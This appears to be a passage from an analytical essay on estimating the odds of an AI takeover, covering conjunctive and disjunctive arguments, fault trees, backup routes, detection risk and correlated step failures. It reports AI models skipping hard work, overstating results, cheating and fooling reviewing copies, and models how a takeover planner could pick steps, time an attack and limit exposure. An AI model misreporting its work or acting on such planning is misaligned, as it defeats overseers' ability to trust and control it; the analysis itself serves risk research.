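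The last row covers the whole execution of a takeover. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligent AI could fail here because it might need experiments that it couldn't run in secret, or because there might be no cheap technology that kills everyone. Harms answers that the earlier rows have already removed much of the difficulty. In the cases that reach the last row, nobody has stopped the AI, so it may not matter much if people can see its experiments. That is a fair use of conditioning, though people who missed the earlier signs could still react to an obvious attack. This row adds little to the blogger's optimism. Even if the AI were certain to win, his total would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

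### The opposite mistake

Harms also says the table leaves out other routes to disaster. People could use an aligned AI to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog considered this possibility separately and gave it an 8% chance. A single hostile AI might do enormous damage even if most AIs were aligned, or humans might lose their influence gradually without any attack. There may also be routes nobody has thought of.

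But adding routes can mislead people in the same way as adding stages. A forecaster who dislikes giving any route less than 5% can list 20 of them and, treating them as independent, calculate a 64% chance that at least one works. The arithmetic is the same as in the running example, where 20 steps at 95% each have a 36% chance of all succeeding. If most of the routes have only a 0.5% chance, or if one obstacle would block nearly all of them, 64% is far too high. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often they call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the impression that it must be probable.

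Harms gives an example of this error, although he uses it to make a point about stages. Suppose someone says that humanity must survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival. Together, these numbers imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. But the chance of surviving a late year such as 2093 should depend on what the world has learned from surviving the previous decades, and a default of 99% ignores that.

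An argument can look like a list of requirements or a list of alternatives, depending on which conclusion one writes down. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader points out that if doom requires many things to be true, then safety requires only that one of them be false. One can read the table above as five ways to be safe or as five failures needed for doom. Carlsmith rewrote his premises as ways for humanity to be fine and got a 95% chance of safety, which matches his 5% chance of catastrophe.

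A cautious forecaster who gives every item on a list a middling probability will get a low probability for any outcome that needs all of them to come true. The same arithmetic makes takeover look unlikely when the list covers what a takeover requires, and makes safety look unlikely when the list, like Harms's, covers what a successful shutdown requires. Real events often have both structures, with several routes that each have several steps, so calling an argument "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" doesn't settle how probable its conclusion is.

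### From forecasts to plans

The preference for moderate probabilities can also affect estimates of whether an AI will carry out a long plan. Someone might give an AI a 95% chance at each of 20 steps because 99.8% sounds reckless. At 95% per step, the plan has a 36% chance of success; at 99.8%, it has a 96% chance. The estimate for each step should also take success at the earlier steps into account, since 19 successes would be a reason to expect more of the AI at step 20, just as Trump's early successes were a reason to expect more of him.

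However, Yudkowsky's criticism applies to sceptics who guess p, and has much less force against sceptics who have measured it. If an AI really fails 5% of the time at each step, given that everything has gone well so far, and can't repair the failures, then its 20-step plan fails 64% of the time whatever anyone believes about it. Execution chains also differ from premise chains because an agent carrying out a plan can look for alternative routes itself, whereas with a premise chain the forecaster has to think of them.

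Greenblatt (2026), chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some evidence about real failures in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes his experience with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks that were difficult to check, they often skipped the hard parts, claimed to have finished and made the results look better than they were. On very difficult tasks, they sometimes cheated without making this clear. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but a misleading write-up could fool the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

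A commenter on the post asked why the same sloppiness wouldn't ruin a takeover. The commenter knew of no conspiracy that had succeeded with such careless members, and couldn't imagine how "a conspiracy of lazy minions" who would rather imitate work than do it could succeed. Hardly anything in the real world is as easy to check as software. The commenter's example was Elizabeth Holmes, who for years kept up a complex deception about the blood-testing company she founded, but failed because the product never worked.

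Someone defending the post replied that its takeover scenario involves AIs far more capable than today's, which could run all the manufacturing and research for a robot army without human help. That army would be much stronger than the conventional armies of early 2026. The defender argued that AIs this capable are not sloppy in any sense that matters, so they could also carry out a takeover if they could agree to attempt one. The commenter, who had already complained that "sufficiently capable" was being used as a deus ex machina, answered that the robot army raised the same problem. Buying equipment for an army involves many tasks that are hard to check, and other people's AIs may be trying to cheat the buyer, so the commenter thought that AIs that stay sloppy won't be able to run the army.

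So the reply mostly assumes the competence that the commenter doubted. Its claim is that if AIs could run an army's whole supply chain, they would be reliable enough for many of the steps in a takeover. This is plausible, and the commenter doesn't really dispute it. Both sides seem to accept that very sloppy AIs would fail and that superhuman, reliable ones might succeed. They disagree about whether the sloppiness will go away, and the army example can't settle that because it assumes the sloppiness is already gone.

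The reply does give one reason to expect improvement. People can tell whether a robot army works much more easily than whether a piece of AI safety research is sound, so developers can train AIs to produce working factories and machines even if they struggle to train them to do good safety research. This supports high success rates at steps with visible results, but gives weaker support for steps such as hiding a plan or predicting how a government will respond. The reply also acknowledges that cooperation between the AIs is complicated, since people might be able to reward some of them for reporting the others.

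Sloppy AIs may be unable to do better, or they may just not be trying. If they aren't trying, their performance on work that people assign may understate how well they would carry out plans of their own. One commenter compared them to slaves who do careless work for their owner but fight hard in a rebellion. The comparison fits AIs that hold back on purpose, but Greenblatt doesn't think he saw that. He attributes the behaviour mainly to habits the models picked up because their training rewarded work that looked good. A model would often admit to leaving a task unfinished as soon as he asked, which is a bit suspicious because it suggests the model could have noticed earlier. But an AI with a habit of skipping difficult parts could also skip them in its own projects, which would do as much damage as a lack of skill.

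Greenblatt's predictions partly support both sides. He thought it about 70% likely that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that they would almost disappear. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. Another commenter noted that many tasks are only hard to check at first. Six months after an AI writes a strategic plan, for example, people can see which of its predictions came true, and developers can use that in training. An AI could become good at strategy or negotiation this way, through ordinary business, before it attempted anything like a takeover.

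## The view that a planner can choose its steps

An AI that is bad at some kind of step can choose a plan that doesn't need it, if one would work. The product model leaves this out because its list of steps is fixed. Some critics of the sceptical view point out that the AI would write the list itself. A capable planner would pick steps it is good at, keep several routes open and wait until its chances were high.

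### Avoiding the weak steps

A commenter accepted titotal's backflip example but expected the AI to know in advance that it would fail at a backflip. It would then choose a plan without backflips, or find a way to learn them without arousing suspicion. Another commenter thought that an AI with enough time could put off any action it might get wrong until it had improved enough to take that action safely.

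The choice of steps can matter more than their number. In the version of the running example with 15 steps that are certain to succeed and five hard steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 17% of the time. If the AI can replace each hard step with four routine steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the plan grows from 20 steps to 35, but it succeeds 82% of the time. In general, replacing a step that has success rate q with k steps that each have success rate r improves the plan whenever rᵏ is greater than q. At these rates, even 30 routine steps would be better than one hard step.

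titotal replied that some backflip steps have no detour, because any takeover plan involves many unpredictable people. But titotal also conceded that a patient plan, in which the AI builds up resources first, is orders of magnitude more likely to work than one that relies on a sudden technical breakthrough. So both sides accept that the choice of plan matters a great deal, and they disagree about how hard the best available plan would be.

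A plan can't be more likely to succeed than any step it has to include. If the AI in the example can avoid four of its five hard steps, it succeeds 60% of the time, and improving the other steps could not raise that above 70%, the success rate of the remaining hard step. If that step had a success rate of 10%, the limit would be 10%. titotal therefore needs only one or two such steps, but has to show that every workable plan contains them and that the AI would do badly at them. titotal describes the kinds of step that would be hard but doesn't show that a plan must include them. The commenters sketch plans without showing that those plans avoid such steps.

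### Several routes and spare steps

A planner can also prepare more than one way to succeed. If m independent routes each succeed with probability R, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − R)ᵐ. A ten-step route at 95% per step succeeds 60% of the time. Two such routes, if independent, both fail 16% of the time, so the AI succeeds 84% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements of steps that each succeed 95% of the time.

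| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route of 20 steps | 36% |
| Two routes of 20 steps, either of which is enough | 59% |
| One route of 10 steps | 60% |
| Two routes of 10 steps, either of which is enough | 84% |
| 20 steps, any 18 of which are enough | 92% |
| 10 stages, with two methods for each stage | 98% |

Part of the rise from 36% to 84% comes from the routes being shorter, since a single ten-step route succeeds 60% of the time. The 92% is the sum, before rounding, of the chances of no failed steps (36%), one (38%) and two (19%). In the last row, a stage fails only if both of its methods fail, which happens one time in 400. That arrangement has 20 steps, as many as the original plan, and they are no more reliable. But the AI must be able to switch methods in the middle of the plan, and a failed method must leave the other one usable.

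In an online discussion of takeover plans, one commenter suggested that an AI might follow a thousand plans at once. The commenter, who admitted to not playing chess, argued that people need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, whereas chess programs seem to change their line of attack from one move to the next. A reply pointed out that this assumes planning takes an AI little effort. Agents built on language models have been weak at medium-term planning and at coping when a plan goes wrong, so the first AIs that could threaten humanity might plan less than people do.

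Running many plans also gives people more chances to notice one of them. Suppose that each ten-step route has a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme, whether or not the route itself works. With m routes running at once, the AI succeeds with probability 0.95ᵐ × (1 − 0.4ᵐ), where 0.4 is the chance that a route fails. This is 57% for one route, 76% for two and 80% for three, but it then falls, and ten routes are little better than one. If the chance of exposure is 20% per route, the AI does best with two routes, and even then it succeeds only 54% of the time. Running a thousand plans at once would make sense only if they were almost impossible to detect, or if people who discovered one learned nothing about the rest.

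### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers draw combinations like these as a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted outcome at the top, the events that could lead to it below, and logic gates in between. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the product of the probabilities that they *don't* happen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of the method was a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

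In a fault tree for AI takeover, the unwanted outcome is that the plan works, so each step the AI completes counts as a fault. The product model is a tree with a single AND gate. Two alternative routes are two AND gates under an OR gate. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome. The 20-step plan has one minimal cut set, containing all 20 steps, so people can stop it by blocking any step. Two separate routes have two, so people must block a step on each. If any 18 of the 20 steps are enough, there are 190 minimal cut sets, and people must block three steps.

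Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a disaster. Six conditions must all hold:

- Such self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can begin it.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
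- The AI doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting.

OR gates appear further down. For example, the AI that begins the process could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain. The emulation branch has an AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Most of the six conditions are premises that a forecaster must believe, and the AI's own steps fall mainly under the failure of containment.

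Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of them highly uncertain. They are also unsure about some of the gates, which they label "AND/OR?". One of these covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the AI, where any one might be enough or all four might be necessary. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the protection fails 6% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. Their description of containment is also ambiguous. They write that it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the AI escapes its later restrictions, but then explain that the AI must get past both. If each has an independent 50% chance of happening, containment fails 75% of the time under the first description and 25% under the second. An error about how the steps combine can therefore matter as much as a large error about p.

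Jackson and colleagues warn that the classical methods assume analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, an assumption that suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI. Analysts who omit a branch under an OR gate will underestimate the probability of the outcome, and an AI that searches for routes may find one they missed. Omitting a condition under an AND gate has the opposite effect.

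The researcher Kaj Sotala's main concern, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), is that most discussion assumes one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over. He agrees with critics that such a specific story has many burdensome details, and lists alternatives to each part of it. For instance, an AI might act freely because it escaped, because its developers released it on purpose, or because people always followed its advice even though it was officially confined. It would also need only the "crucial capabilities" for its route, and could be bad at everything else. Sotala's earlier series, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), adds that the routes can be combined, since an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a faster way to gain more.

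In a LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a critic objected that Sotala had left out many other things that would have to happen. Sotala's list supports part of this objection, because an AI needs both a source of power and a way to act freely, however many alternatives it has for each. Some of the alternatives also depend on people's decisions. A forecaster should count the chance that developers release an AI voluntarily, but the AI can't choose that route on its own.

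### One weak step and twenty fairly good ones

Twenty steps at 95% have the same product as one step at 36% and 19 certain ones. But the two plans respond very differently to improvements:

| Change | 20 steps at 95% | One step at 36%, 19 certain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| Avoid the weakest step, or make it certain | 38% | 100% |
| Add an independent second method for the weakest step | 38% | 59% |
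| Halve the failure rate of every step | 60% | 68% |

A planner gains a lot by finding a way around a step if the difficulty lies in that step alone. But if the difficulty is spread evenly across the plan, avoiding one step hardly helps, and the AI needs greater reliability or backup methods throughout. A sceptic who knows only the product of the steps' probabilities can't tell which situation the AI is in.

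People trying to stop the plan can concentrate on whichever necessary step is easiest to guard, even if it isn't the one the AI finds hardest. Halving the success rate of any necessary step halves the whole plan's chance of success, whether that step started at 95% or 36%.

Failures also differ in the damage they do. Suppose the AI fails 5% of the time at each of its 20 steps, but only a fifth of these failures end the plan, and the rest spoil something the plan can do without. The chance of a plan-ending failure is then 1% per step, and the plan succeeds 82% of the time. Using a measured error rate in the product model would therefore require knowing what fraction of the errors end the plan.

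### Routes that share a step

The 84% for two ten-step routes assumes that they succeed or fail independently. A second route helps less if it tends to fail when the first does. If the routes share one step, and it succeeds 95% of the time like the others, the figure falls only to 82%. But if the shared step succeeds 36% of the time, the AI succeeds 31% of the time, and even a hundred more routes through that step could not raise this above 36%. Routes that share no steps can still depend on the same skill, and an AI without that skill would probably fail on all of them.

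In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in a very wide variety of ways. If people trained such an AI not to lie, for example, it could find a plan that didn't involve anything it counted as lying. An AI that can win only through a few specific mechanisms has less room to do this, so even fairly imprecise training might block the paths it has. Carlsmith is discussing an AI's inhibitions, but the same reasoning applies to skills it lacks and defences it can't get past. A planner's freedom to choose its steps therefore depends on its ability, because a more capable AI has more routes that would work.

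### Waiting for better odds

A planner can also decline to act. If the best plan has a 36% chance of success today and the AI would lose nothing by waiting, a patient AI won't attempt it. The sceptic's calculation would then explain why no takeover has happened yet, but it wouldn't show that a later attempt would fail.

titotal's reply is that rival AIs make waiting risky. In a simple model of this, P(t) is the AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time t, and N(t) is the number of AIs that would then fight over the result, adjusted for their strength. If they all have an equal chance in that fight, the AI's overall chance is P(t)/N(t). Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year. If N grows by half each year, the AI does best to wait almost seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, and its overall chance rises from 1% to about 7%. If N triples each year, every delay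 makes things worse, and the AI should attack at once despite the 1% odds. titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario and thinks it the more realistic case, while acknowledging that this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety.

Sotala reaches a similar conclusion, even though his work supports the argument that there are many routes to takeover. He describes AIs that turn against humanity despite a low chance of success because they expect their chances to get worse. They might still kill a great many people before anyone contained them.

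The model assumes that every AI is a single-minded maximiser whose goals conflict with those of every other AI, which titotal accepts only for the sake of argument. Some commenters thought that rival AIs might agree on a compromise goal instead of fighting, while another doubted that such an agreement could be enforced. Time pressure could also lead many AIs to attempt a takeover. If 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. titotal agrees that one of them might succeed by luck, although tighter security after the early failures would lower the odds for the rest.

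### Whether an AI can judge its own abilities

The planner's advantages described so far depend on it knowing what it is good at. An AI can pick the better of two routes as long as it ranks them correctly, even if it is overconfident about both. But to decide when to stop waiting, it needs to know roughly how likely it is to succeed. An overconfident AI would act too early, as titotal expects many early AIs to do.

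How well a planner ranks its options matters a lot over several choices. Suppose that at each of five steps an AI can choose between a method that works 95% of the time and one that works 70% of the time. If it always picks the better method, it gets through all five steps 77% of the time. If it picks the better method only 60% of the time, its success rate falls to 44%, compared with 38% if it chose by coin toss.

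Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 difficult software tasks. After reviewing the finished work, agents using Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, when the true success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex agents estimated 73% against a true 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 agents estimated 61% against 27%. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks only slightly better than chance. When one task in a pair was later solved and the other failed, the agents had given the solved task the higher estimate between 53% and 64% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but didn't remove it.

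*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the choice a planner would face. Each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. A model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too much work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

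Newer models may do better than these, but general ability doesn't guarantee it. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models were usually no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though the Claude models did get better at predicting this for single-step tasks.

Agents often change course during a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models that searched the web to answer hard questions. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 85% when it found the right person. An agent's confidence halfway through a run was a poor guide to whether it would succeed, and became a good one only at the end. This does little harm in a web search, where the agent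 can start again, but in a plan where a failed step exposes the AI, finding out at the end would be too late.

Training can improve this kind of judgement. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for predicting whether it would complete tasks in a simulated household. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. After training, the model could often predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had trouble distinguishing a good attempt at a task from a bad one. The training used almost 2,900 attempts with known outcomes. An AI could build a similar record for ordinary work, but for a step that it could try only once and in secret, it would have to rely on judgement learned from other tasks, which might not carry over.

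## What correlation between steps does to the product

An opponent who overlooks one intrusion may well overlook the next, and an AI that lacks a skill will fail at every step that requires it. The product model leaves out such links between steps, as did most of the calculations about backup routes. With each step's reliability fixed at 95%, a 20-step plan can succeed 36% of the time, 81% of the time or never, depending on how the steps are linked.

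### Two steps

Write 1 for a step that succeeds and 0 for a step that fails. The chance that two steps both succeed is then the average of the two numbers multiplied together. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance

If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the product model is right. If success at one step goes with success at the other, the covariance is positive and the plan succeeds more often than the product model predicts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the same identity using the correlation ρ, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

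P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In their example, two steps depend on one toss of a fair coin. The plan succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Each step has a 50% chance of success either way, so the product model gives 25% for both plans.

Correlation can change the result much less when there are only two steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. The product is 90.25%, and the true probability that both succeed lies between 90%, if the steps never fail together, and 95%, if they always do.

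The same covariance adds to the chance that both steps fail, because covariance doesn't change when success and failure are swapped at both steps. Positive correlation therefore raises the chances of complete success and complete failure by the same amount, and makes mixed results less likely. This helps a plan that needs both steps but hurts a plan in which either step would be enough.

### The range for twenty steps

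With 20 steps, the range is far wider, and the separate success rates are compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%. In 10,000 attempts at the running example, each step fails 500 times. If all the failures fall in the same 500 attempts, the other 9,500 succeed. If each step fails in a different 500 attempts, the failures cover all 10,000 attempts and none succeeds.

The general limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The chance that all the steps succeed can't be higher than the success rate of the least reliable step. It also can't be lower than one minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or lower than zero. For 20 equally reliable steps, this gives:

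| Per-step success rate | Lowest possible | Product model | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 67% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 82% | 99% |

Dependence between steps affects whether failures bunch together in a few attempts or spread out over many, but not the average number of failed steps, which is one per attempt in the running example. When failures are rare, they can't spoil many attempts even if they are spread out, so the product is already close to the lowest possible chance of success. At 99% per step, the least favourable dependence lowers the plan's chance of success by two percentage points, while the most favourable raises it by 17.

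### A common cause

Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the AI succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time, and in the tenth it succeeds only 54.5% of the time. In the bad case, it might lack a skill that every step needs, or face an opponent who suspected it from the start. The steps are independent within each case, and the average success rate per step is still 95%. But the plan succeeds 90% of the time in the good cases and almost never in the bad one, so it succeeds 81% of the time overall.

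An attempt still has one failed step on average, with an average of 0.1 in each good case and 9.1 in the bad case. One failure is enough to ruin an attempt, so most of the failures in the bad case make no difference. The chain rule gives the same answer. As in the Trump example, early successes are evidence of a good case, so the AI's conditional success rate rises from 95% at the first step to 97% at the second, 98% at the third and more than 99% by the fifth.

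If the success rate per step, p, varies between cases but is the same for every step within a case, the product model underestimates the plan's chance of success. The true chance is the average of pⁿ, where n is the number of steps, but the product model averages p first and then raises it to the power n. This gives a lower figure for any plan of two or more steps, by Jensen's inequality, because the graph of pⁿ curves upwards. For example, if p is 100% in half the cases and 90% in the other half, a 20-step plan succeeds 100% of the time in the first half and 12% in the second, or 56% overall. The product model uses the average rate of 95% and gives 36%.

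In that even mix, the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.05. It would be hard to notice in data on pairs of steps, because both steps would succeed 90.5% of the time, compared with 90.25% if they were independent. Even an exact measurement of the correlation wouldn't be enough to calculate the plan's chance of success, since Lin and colleagues point out that correlations between pairs don't determine what happens over more than two steps. If 1% of cases have a success rate of about 45% per step and the rest have 95.5%, the correlation is again about 0.05, but the 20-step plan succeeds 39% of the time, compared with 56% in the even mix.

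The averaging effect appears in results from τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer service requests. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on a single try and had a 25% chance of succeeding on eight tries in a row. Multiplying eight 61% chances together gives only 2%. A natural explanation is that the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and usually fails at others. These are repeated tries at the same task rather than steps in a plan, but the arithmetic is the same.

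The 81% is the plan's chance of success as estimated by someone who doesn't know which case the AI is in. It doesn't mean that a common cause makes any particular AI more capable. A sceptic who has good reason to think that an AI is in the bad case, perhaps because it lacks a crucial skill, should still expect its plan to fail. But a sceptic who knows only that the average is 95% can get to 36% only by also assuming that the cases are all alike.

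### Chains and backups

Steps can be positively linked in several ways, including through a common cause. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) found a general condition under which the product is too low, in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a report for Boeing's research laboratories. A journal published a version of the theory in 1967 as *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*.

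Their condition, positive association, concerns scores that never go down when a failed step becomes a successful one, such as the number of successful steps. It holds if every pair of such scores has a covariance of zero or more. Independent steps meet it, as do the steps in the common-cause example.

The theorem follows quickly from the definition. Let one score be 1 if the first step succeeds, and let the other be 1 if all the remaining steps succeed. Since their covariance can't be negative, the chance that all the steps succeed is at least the first step's success rate times the chance that the rest all succeed. Repeating this for the remaining steps gives:

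P(all steps succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the successes are positively associated, then so are the failures. The chance that all the steps fail is therefore also at least the product of their failure rates, which means that:

P(at least one step succeeds) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

So when steps are positively associated, the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that a whole chain succeeds, and the usual independence formula gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one of several alternatives succeeds. The correlation that helps an AI complete a chain also makes its backups less valuable. The table applies the common-cause example to the earlier arrangements for a planner with several routes, with every step still succeeding 95% of the time on average.

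| Arrangement | Independent steps | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One route of 20 steps | 36% | 81% |
| Two routes of 20 steps, either of which is enough | 59% | 89% |
| One route of 10 steps | 60% | 86% |
| Two routes of 10 steps, either of which is enough | 84% | 90% |
| 20 steps, any 18 of which are enough | 92% | 90% |
| 10 stages, with two methods for each stage | 98% | 91% |

When the steps are independent, the choice of arrangement can raise the AI's chance of success from 36% to 98%. With the common cause, the arrangement matters much less, because every arrangement does well in the good cases and nearly all fail in the bad one. In the last row, correlation lowers the AI's chance of success because both methods for a stage fail together 2.1% of the time instead of 0.25%, almost always in the bad case.

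If a common cause raises the success rate of each route, the routes can't also be treated as independent backups. With the common cause, each ten-step route succeeds 86% of the time, and the chance that at least one of two routes succeeds is 90%, not the 98% that the independence formula would give.

For two steps, a covariance of zero or more is enough to make them positively associated. For three or more, it isn't enough that every pair has a covariance of zero or more. Suppose the first step succeeds if one fair coin lands heads, the second if another fair coin lands heads, and the third if the two coins land differently. Every pair of steps is independent, so the correlations are all zero. But the three steps can never all succeed, while the product model gives a 12.5% chance that they will.

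Esary and colleagues give a lower bound on the reliability of machines. They call it "conservative, as is usually desired in practice", since an engineer would rather underestimate a machine's reliability than overestimate it. But in a forecast of AI takeover, the machine's reliability corresponds to the AI's chance of success, so a lower bound is optimistic because it understates the danger.

The theorem also doesn't show how far the plan's actual chance of success lies above the product. According to *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014), people who use positively associated variables often tacitly assume that the chance that none of the events happens is close to what it would be if the events were independent. If the events are failed steps, this is the chance that the plan succeeds, and the common-cause example shows that the assumption can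 be badly wrong.

### Errors that breed errors

Steps can also become correlated because one error leads to others. An agent that misreads a document, for example, may make several bad decisions based on it. If the plan needs an error-free run, the later errors don't lower its chance of success below what the product model predicts, because the first error has already made the plan fail. By the chain rule, the chance of success depends only on the hazards, which are the probabilities of an error at each step given no error so far.

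Suppose an AI fails 5% of the time at each step until it makes an error, and 30% of the time at each step after that. It completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time. But its average success rate across all steps of many such runs is 86%, and 0.86 to the 20th power is only 5%. This estimate is about seven times too low because the average includes errors made in runs that already contained one.

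The later errors do reduce the AI's chance of succeeding after a mistake. A plan that can survive any one failed step succeeds 74% of the time if the steps are independent. With the 30% failure rate after an error, it succeeds only 43% of the time, because the AI usually makes another error after the first.

Wang and colleagues use a model to show why recovery matters. An agent's run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. In their illustrative example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Either way, about 5% of runs complete all 100 steps without ever being contaminated.

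In experiments, language models have made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports that a model keeping a running count carried a planted error forward in all 20 runs unless it received reminders of the right number. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy fell over a long task even when the record of earlier answers contained no errors. This decline makes a first error more likely at later steps, so it does lower the chance of an error-free run.

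The sceptical argument assumes that any failure ends the plan. If so, the tendency of one error to make later errors more likely gives the sceptic no extra support, because the plan is over after the first error. If the plan can survive some failures, that tendency is a reason to doubt that an AI would recover as easily as its success rate on ordinary steps suggests.

### The derivation in *Beyond pass@1*

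Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about correlated errors. They tested ten AI models on tasks of different lengths and found that success rates fell as the tasks got longer. In an appendix, they argue that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than the independent product. They let each step fail with probability ε and give every pair of failures a covariance of ρε², so their ρ is not the usual correlation. They then claim that for T steps:

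P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

The appendix's formula contradicts the identity for two steps, which gives the chance that both succeed as (1 − ε)² + ρε². A positive covariance therefore raises that chance. If two steps, each with a 95% chance of success, always fail together, the plan succeeds 95% of the time, but the formula gives a maximum of 86%. For the 20-step plan with a common cause, the formula gives a maximum of about 1%, but the true figure is 81%.

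The appendix correctly calculates that positive covariance increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but then treats the higher variance as a reason to expect fewer error-free runs. If the average number of failures stays the same, a higher variance can just as well come from more runs with many failures and more with none, as in the common-cause example.

The mistake is also visible in the last term, where the appendix subtracts the covariance. The inclusion–exclusion principle gives the chance of no failures by starting from 1, subtracting the chance of failure at each step, adding back the chance that each pair of steps fails together, and continuing with larger groups. The covariance first enters through the pairs, so it should be added.

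In the main text, Khanal and colleagues also write that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε × exp(ρT). This can't hold for long tasks, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

Their data don't support the general conclusion either. They predict success on longer tasks by assuming that medium tasks have about twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks about four times as many. Both of their example models did worse than predicted. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 22% of long tasks rather than the predicted 33%, and Mistral Nemo at 12% of medium tasks rather than 29%. But repeating the calculation for all ten models shows that six did worse than predicted on medium tasks and eight did better on long ones.

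Where models did worse than the product, positive correlation alone can't be the reason, because it would raise success above the product. Longer tasks may have harder steps. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. They see this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

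It may still be true that a confused agent tends to stay confused. That would explain why agents often fail to recover, but it wouldn't make error-free runs rarer than the product model predicts.

### When earlier success makes later steps harder

Dependence between steps lowers a plan's chance of success when success at some steps is correlated with failure at others. An extreme example is drawing all 20 cards from a pack that contains one marked card. Each draw, considered alone, has a 95% chance of being safe, but the chance of never drawing the marked card is zero. Every safe draw leaves fewer safe cards, so the chance that the next draw is safe falls from 95% at the first draw to 50% at the nineteenth and 0% at the last.

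The effect is much weaker if the pack is large. Drawing 20 cards from a pack of 400 with 20 marked ones avoids all the marked cards 35% of the time, compared with 36% for independent steps. In *Negative Association of Random Variables*, Joag-Dev and Proschan study a general form of this dependence, which includes drawing without replacement. For negatively associated steps, the inequalities reverse, so the product is an upper bound on the probability that every step in a chain succeeds, and the independence formula is a lower bound on the probability that at least one of several alternatives succeeds.

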